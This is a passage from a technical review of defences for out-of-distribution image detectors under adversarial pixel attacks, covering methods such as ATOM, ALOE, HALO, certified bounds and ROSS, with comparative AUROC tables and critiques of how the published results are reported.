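In one example, an aeroplane image's distance from the training data fell from about 2,800, a typical value for CIFAR-10, to about 600. CIFAR-100 images are typically at about 1,000, so the altered aeroplane looked more normal than most of them. Fort also moved a CIFAR-100 picture of a crab from about 1,000 to about 2,800, which shows that the opposite error is possible, but reported AUROC only for altered OOD images.

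The relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts a background distance, held up best under attack. Its advantage was smaller when the OOD data were images of house numbers: the plain Mahalanobis score fell from 99.4% to 34.5%, and the relative score fell from 97.2% to 43.2%. Fort calls this weak evidence that far OOD images may be easier to disguise than near ones.

The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the system first enlarges the 32-by-32 originals. The figures above are for changes to the enlarged image, which has 144 times as many pixel values. When Fort altered the originals instead, with the same limit per pixel, the plain Mahalanobis score kept an AUROC of 93.1% and the relative score 90.1%. This comparison used only 32 altered images, but the difference for the plain score is 52 points. An attacker who can only submit small images is therefore much less dangerous to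 this detector than one who can alter the enlarged version.

### What averaging two networks adds

Fort then averaged the scores of two networks: the same vision transformer and a ResNet-transformer hybrid. Both took images of 224 by 224 pixels. The attack targeted the averaged score, with the same limit of 1/255.

| Score | Network | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Transformer | 97.7 | 56.1 |
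| Mahalanobis | Hybrid | 97.0 | 54.9 |
| Mahalanobis | Both, averaged | 97.9 | 68.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Transformer | 96.9 | 69.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Hybrid | 97.1 | 68.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Both, averaged | 97.7 | 78.6 |

With the relative score, the pair fell from 97.69% to 78.64%, a drop of 19.05 points. The paper misprints the drop as 9.05 points, which makes the ensemble look more robust than it was.

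Under attack, the pair outperformed its better member by 12.5 points with the plain score and 8.8 with the relative score. Comparing the pair's 68.7% with the 41.3% in the earlier table would be misleading, since the same transformer alone kept 56.1% at the lower resolution. Switching one network to the relative score worked slightly better than adding a second network, and it avoids having to train and run another one.

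The first-order approximation behind ODIN's adjustment also suggests why averaging helps. The sum of the absolute values in a score's gradient roughly determines how far a small attack can raise that score. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradients of two networks' scores are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Each sum is 4, but the average gradient is (3, 0), with a sum of 3, so the attack loses a quarter of its effect. If the gradients of M networks were completely unrelated, the effect would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√M. Two networks would reduce it to about 71%, and an attacker could make up for that by changing each pixel 1.4 times as much. Networks trained on the same images probably have related gradients, so averaging them would give even less protection.

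An averaged score is still a single function, so an attacker can follow its gradient without having to fool each network. Suppose the threshold is 5 and an OOD image scores 2 on both networks. Raising one score to 8.1 lifts the average above the threshold, even if the other score stays at 2. The minimum rule, which rejects an input if either score is too low, would force the attacker to raise both. But it also makes it easier to get an in-distribution image rejected, because lowering one score is enough. The maximum rule has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Changing the rule can therefore shift the weakness from one type of error to the other, but it doesn't remove it.

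Fort's result is weak evidence for ensembles as a defence, because it covers only a two-member ensemble, one simple attack, 128 altered images and one pair of datasets. A stronger attack might have lowered the 78.6% further. Ensembles of adversarial example detectors also did well in early tests, then failed against attacks designed to defeat them.

A similar objection applies to combining layers of one network. Karunanayake and colleagues describe an attack by Kaya and colleagues that makes altered images statistically similar to ordinary ones at every layer at once. The attack has to target every layer because images that look normal at one can still stand out at another. It evaded four adversarial example detectors, one OOD detector and two detectors of shifts in whole datasets.

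### Training on altered outliers

Most defences retrain the network and build on outlier exposure, a method that adds a large collection of unrelated images to the training data and teaches the network to give every class the same probability on them. Outlier exposure works very well on natural OOD images but provides almost no protection against an attack. In a CIFAR-10 test in *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), the FPR95 of outlier exposure rose from 3.7% to 99.9% when the attacker could change each pixel of an OOD image by up to 8/255.

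Hein and colleagues, whose theorem explains overconfidence far from the training data, proposed training on altered outliers. For every outlier x', their method (ACET) searches for the permitted change d that makes the network most confident, and then trains the network to be uncertain about the result:

loss = classification loss + λ · max over d of CE(uniform, f(x' + d))

Here f gives the class probabilities, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when those probabilities are all equal.

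ATOM, the method of Chen and colleagues, also chooses which outliers to train on. Most random outliers are so different from the training images that the network already rejects them, and it learns little from them. Each round of training on CIFAR-10 works as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from a large outlier collection.
2. Score them with the current network and sort them from the most to the least in-distribution.
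3. Skip the first 12.5% and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train the network to put these images in an extra "none of these" class, altering half of them to look as in-distribution as possible.

The probability of the extra class then serves as the OOD score. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over six OOD datasets. In the corruption test, the attacker chooses the most misleading of 75 blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded versions of each image.

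| Training method | No attack | Corruption | Pixel changes up to 8/255 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7 | 56.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| ACET | 12.3 | 66.9 | 74.5 | 96.9 |
| ATOM | 1.7 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 38.9 |

Selecting outliers and altering them both improve ATOM's detection under the pixel attack. FPR95 was about 24 points higher when the outliers were chosen at random and 79 points higher when none were altered. ATOM shows no visible loss of performance on natural OOD images, and Chen and colleagues report that it preserves classification accuracy. With CIFAR-100, however, corruption and pixel changes together raised FPR95 to 93.4%.

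Neither these tests nor the training includes altered in-distribution images. The same research group's other method, ALOE, trains on altered versions of both in-distribution images and outliers. It finds the change to each training photograph that most harms classification, and the change to each outlier that most raises confidence. The next table shows results when the attacker changes both in-distribution and OOD images by up to 1/255. Both methods use the ODIN score.

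| Training data | Method | AUROC, no attack (%) | AUROC, attacked (%) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Outlier exposure | 99.9 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| Traffic signs | ALOE | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 98.6 | 34.3 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | 98.6 | 92.7 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 90.1 | 20.0 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 85.8 | 66.6 | 71.6 |

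The loss is tiny for traffic signs and CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it is about four points of clean AUROC and three of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AUROC under attack was high, but FPR95 was still 41.6%, which is a considerable weakness. When the attacker could change each pixel by 4/255, FPR95 rose to 78.5% and AUROC fell to 78.8%.

Chen and colleagues also tested ALOE on photographs altered slightly to fool only the classifier. On CIFAR-10, ALOE with ODIN rejected 8.7% of these images. That low rate is good for robust OOD detection, but unified detection would count the other 91.3% as misses.

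### A discriminator on robust features

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked earlier defences with changes of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, almost all the defences did worse than guessing. They argue that the original tests were too weak because some papers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector, some had allowed only very small changes, and some had left in-distribution images unaltered.

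Their own method, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), separates detection from classification:

1. Train a classifier to withstand altered images, then remove its last layer. The rest of the network extracts features that small changes can't easily disturb.
2. Train a generator to produce artificial feature vectors that resemble those of in-distribution images.
3. Train a discriminator to tell in-distribution features from those of real outliers and from the generated ones. During this step, alter the in-distribution images and the real outliers to mislead the discriminator as much as possible.

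The generator extends the training data beyond the available outliers. It produces features rather than images because features have far fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate. The method does not alter the generated features, since the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator. In a two-dimensional example, altering the generated points as well produced no robustness, probably because they kept changing during training.

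The same example shows why protecting a detector against altered OOD points can make it more vulnerable to altered in-distribution points. Training on altered OOD points drew the decision boundary more tightly around the in-distribution points. This left less room inside the boundary for OOD points, but it also meant that a smaller change could move an in-distribution point outside.

### Several defences under one test

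Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, retrained earlier defences on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network and outlier data, and attacked all of them with changes of up to 8/255. Their method, HALO, trains on altered versions of both in-distribution and outlier images, and penalises any change in the network's output between an image and its altered version. An additional term keeps the network sensitive to changes well beyond the limit, because losing that sensitivity would reduce its accuracy.

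The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Training method | No attack | In-distribution images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 |

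ATOM's clean detection remains excellent, but an attacker can nearly always get good images rejected. The other four methods resist both errors to some extent, but all of them detect less well when there is no attack. HALO's clean AUROC is 5.5 points lower than ordinary outlier exposure's, and ALOE's is 20 points lower. ALOE's drop was barely noticeable when it had to withstand changes of 1/255.

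Much of ATD's average comes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where its AUROC was 95.5% with both sides under attack. On the other five datasets it averaged 39.6%, compared with 58.8% for HALO. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD overfits to simple images like MNIST's. They trained ATD without the extra data that its feature extractor originally used. Adding that data raised ATD's AUROC on house numbers from 37.6% to 54.2% under the combined attack, while HALO with extra data reached 64.6%.

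*RODEO* (2025), which trains on outliers adapted to the in-distribution data, shows the same trade-off within a single method. Without adversarial training, it reports an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 93.1% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Adversarial training lowered the clean AUROC to 87.4% and raised the AUROC under attack to 70.2%.

The best score for an ordinary network may not be the best for a robust one. The relative Mahalanobis score was the most robust of the scores Fort tested on an ordinarily trained transformer, but with HALO's network it was the weakest of seven when the attacker altered both in-distribution and OOD inputs. Without an attack, it averaged 83.2% on HALO's network, against 91.1% for the entropy-based GEN score. The attack on HALO wasn't designed for the relative Mahalanobis score, so one that was could lower the result further.

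### Certified bounds

A test can only show that particular attacks fail, whereas certified methods calculate a limit that no attack within the permitted size can exceed. Karunanayake et al. describe two certified methods, GOOD (Bitterwolf et al.) and ProoD (Meinke et al.). Both use interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range an attacker could give it and carries the ranges through the network.

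Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output is lowest at 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 and highest at 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The method passes this range to the next layer and repeats the calculation through the rest of the network, which gives an upper limit on the network's confidence. If the limit for an OOD image is below the threshold, no permitted change to the image can make the detector accept it.

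The limits can be much too wide because the method treats connected quantities as independent. If two units both output a, whose range is 0.2 wide, and the next unit subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, so the network has to learn weights that keep the ranges narrow.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10, GOOD guarantees an AUROC of 67.8% against pixel changes of up to 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.6/255), and actual attacks lowered it to 68.6%. The worst case must lie between these figures, so the bound is nearly exact. ProoD guarantees 49.0%, and attacks lowered its AUROC to 49.9%. Even a 49% guarantee is useful, because an attacker can push an ordinary detector's AUROC close to zero.

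GOOD certifies the classifier, so the need for narrow ranges also constrains classification. ProoD certifies a separate network that only distinguishes in-distribution from OOD images, and combines it with an ordinary classifier. This keeps classification accuracy high, but ProoD's guarantee is 19 points weaker than GOOD's. Both methods certify only that altered OOD images stay detectable, so an attacker may still be able to get in-distribution images rejected.

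### Smoothing without retraining

The most recent of these defences, ROSS, works with an already trained network. Stoica and colleagues published it in May 2026. For each input, the detector makes 25 copies with random noise and computes an existing score, such as GEN, for every copy. It then takes the median m and the median absolute deviation s, which is the typical distance of the 25 scores from m. The final score is

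S = min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) · (1 + 0.05/s)

where c is the value that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed. Noise tends to change the scores of OOD images more, so the formula gives a bonus to images with stable scores. Suppose c is 5. An image with a median of 7 and a deviation of 0.1 gets a score of 8, while one with the same median and a deviation of 0.5 gets 7.2. An image with a median of 4 gets no bonus, however stable its scores are, because some far OOD images have scores that are low but very steady.

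ROSS is a kind of ensemble that varies the input instead of the network. It takes the median of the scores for the varied copies, which makes it harder for an attacker to change the result through a few extreme scores. If five copies score 2, 2, 3, 3 and 20, their average is 6 but their median is 3.

An image receives the bonus only if its median is already above the cut-off c, so at that cut-off ROSS makes exactly the same decisions as the median alone. On unattacked images with CIFAR-10 and GEN, FPR95 nevertheless improved from 53.8% for the median to 45.8% for ROSS. By the formula, this can happen only if the test used a threshold higher than c, which means that c accepted more than 95% of the good test images. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the two differed by less than half a point. Stoica and colleagues compare ROSS with the median only on unattacked images, so their results don't show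 how much the bonus contributes to robustness.

For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255, GEN alone had an AUROC of 26.0% when the attacker altered only in-distribution images and 3.5% when the attacker altered only OOD images. The next table shows how ROSS with GEN performed at different noise levels.

| Noise level | No attack | In-distribution images attacked | OOD images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
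| 0.025 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

The main experiments use a noise level of 0.1. At that level, AUROC on clean images is 6.4 points lower than at the lowest noise level, and FPR95 rises from 32.2% to 45.8%, though Stoica and colleagues call the loss minimal. The best version, which uses a score based on the distance to class boundaries, reached about 59% in both directions. On CIFAR-100, the same version fell to 42.6% and 44.7%, which is worse than guessing.

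The balance between attacks on in-distribution images and attacks on OOD images is an improvement. On CIFAR-10, a detector that uses the lowest score near the input kept 54.1% against attacks on in-distribution images but only 19.6% against attacks on OOD images. Stoica and colleagues expect ODIN, which pushes scores up, to have the opposite weakness. Their CIFAR-100 results at 4/255 support this, with 27.8% for attacked in-distribution images and 31.4% for attacked OOD images. The paper's text swaps these two figures. On CIFAR-10 the order reverses, with 50.4% for attacked in-distribution images and 25.9% for attacked OOD images, so the explanation doesn't always hold.

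In the main experiments, the attacker targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS as a whole. An additional attack on ROSS itself, which took the random noise into account, was weaker by about three points of AUROC. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test covered only one adaptive attack, at 4/255, on a version with five noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues present ROSS as a low-overhead first line of defence, and running the 25 copies in parallel raised the time per image from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. They accept that methods such as ALOE and ATOM may still be preferable against stronger attacks.

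### Why the published figures don't line up

Readers could easily rank these defences by their reported AUROC under attack. The table shows what such a ranking would mix together.

| Defence | Attacked images | Largest change | Training data | Reported AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE with ODIN | both sides | 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.7 |
| ATOM | OOD only | 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 88.9 |
| Two networks, relative Mahalanobis | OOD only | 1/255, after enlargement | CIFAR-100 | 78.6 |
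| GOOD | OOD only | 2.6/255 | CIFAR-10 | 67.8, guaranteed |
| ROSS, best version | one side at a time | 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 59 |

ALOE comes first here, but it reached 35.9% in the common test by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, which used changes eight times as large on both sides. The network, the outliers and the detection score also differed, so the larger changes may not explain the whole gap. Even results under identical limits can be hard to compare. Fort's limit of 1/255 applied to 442,368 pixel values in the main experiment, while the tests of ALOE applied it to 3,072.

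The attack also has to be designed for the score the detector uses. An attack designed for one score may barely affect another, which makes the second detector look robust. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured this effect on HALO, using house numbers as OOD data and attacking both in-distribution and OOD images. HALO's AUROC was 57.5% when the attack targeted HALO and 83.5% when the altered images came from an attack on ATD. Testing with only the transferred images would have overstated HALO's AUROC under attack by 26 points.

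An attacker can do more than make small pixel changes. Karunanayake and colleagues report that Yoon and colleagues searched for misleading OOD images by rotating, recolouring or generating them. ATOM's AUROC in this test was 69.4%, compared with 88.9% against the pixel changes it had trained on.

Collecting the results in one place doesn't solve the problem. The survey's summary table lists a method whose guaranteed AUROC (49.0%) is higher than its AUROC under attack (27.0%), which is impossible if the two figures describe the same test.

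Robust OOD detection has no common benchmark like the OpenOOD leaderboard for ordinary OOD detectors or the RobustBench library for robust classifiers. The retest of HALO and competing methods comes closest, but the winning method's developers ran it, and it mostly uses CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, none of the methods had an AUROC above 50% when the attacker could alter both in-distribution and OOD inputs.
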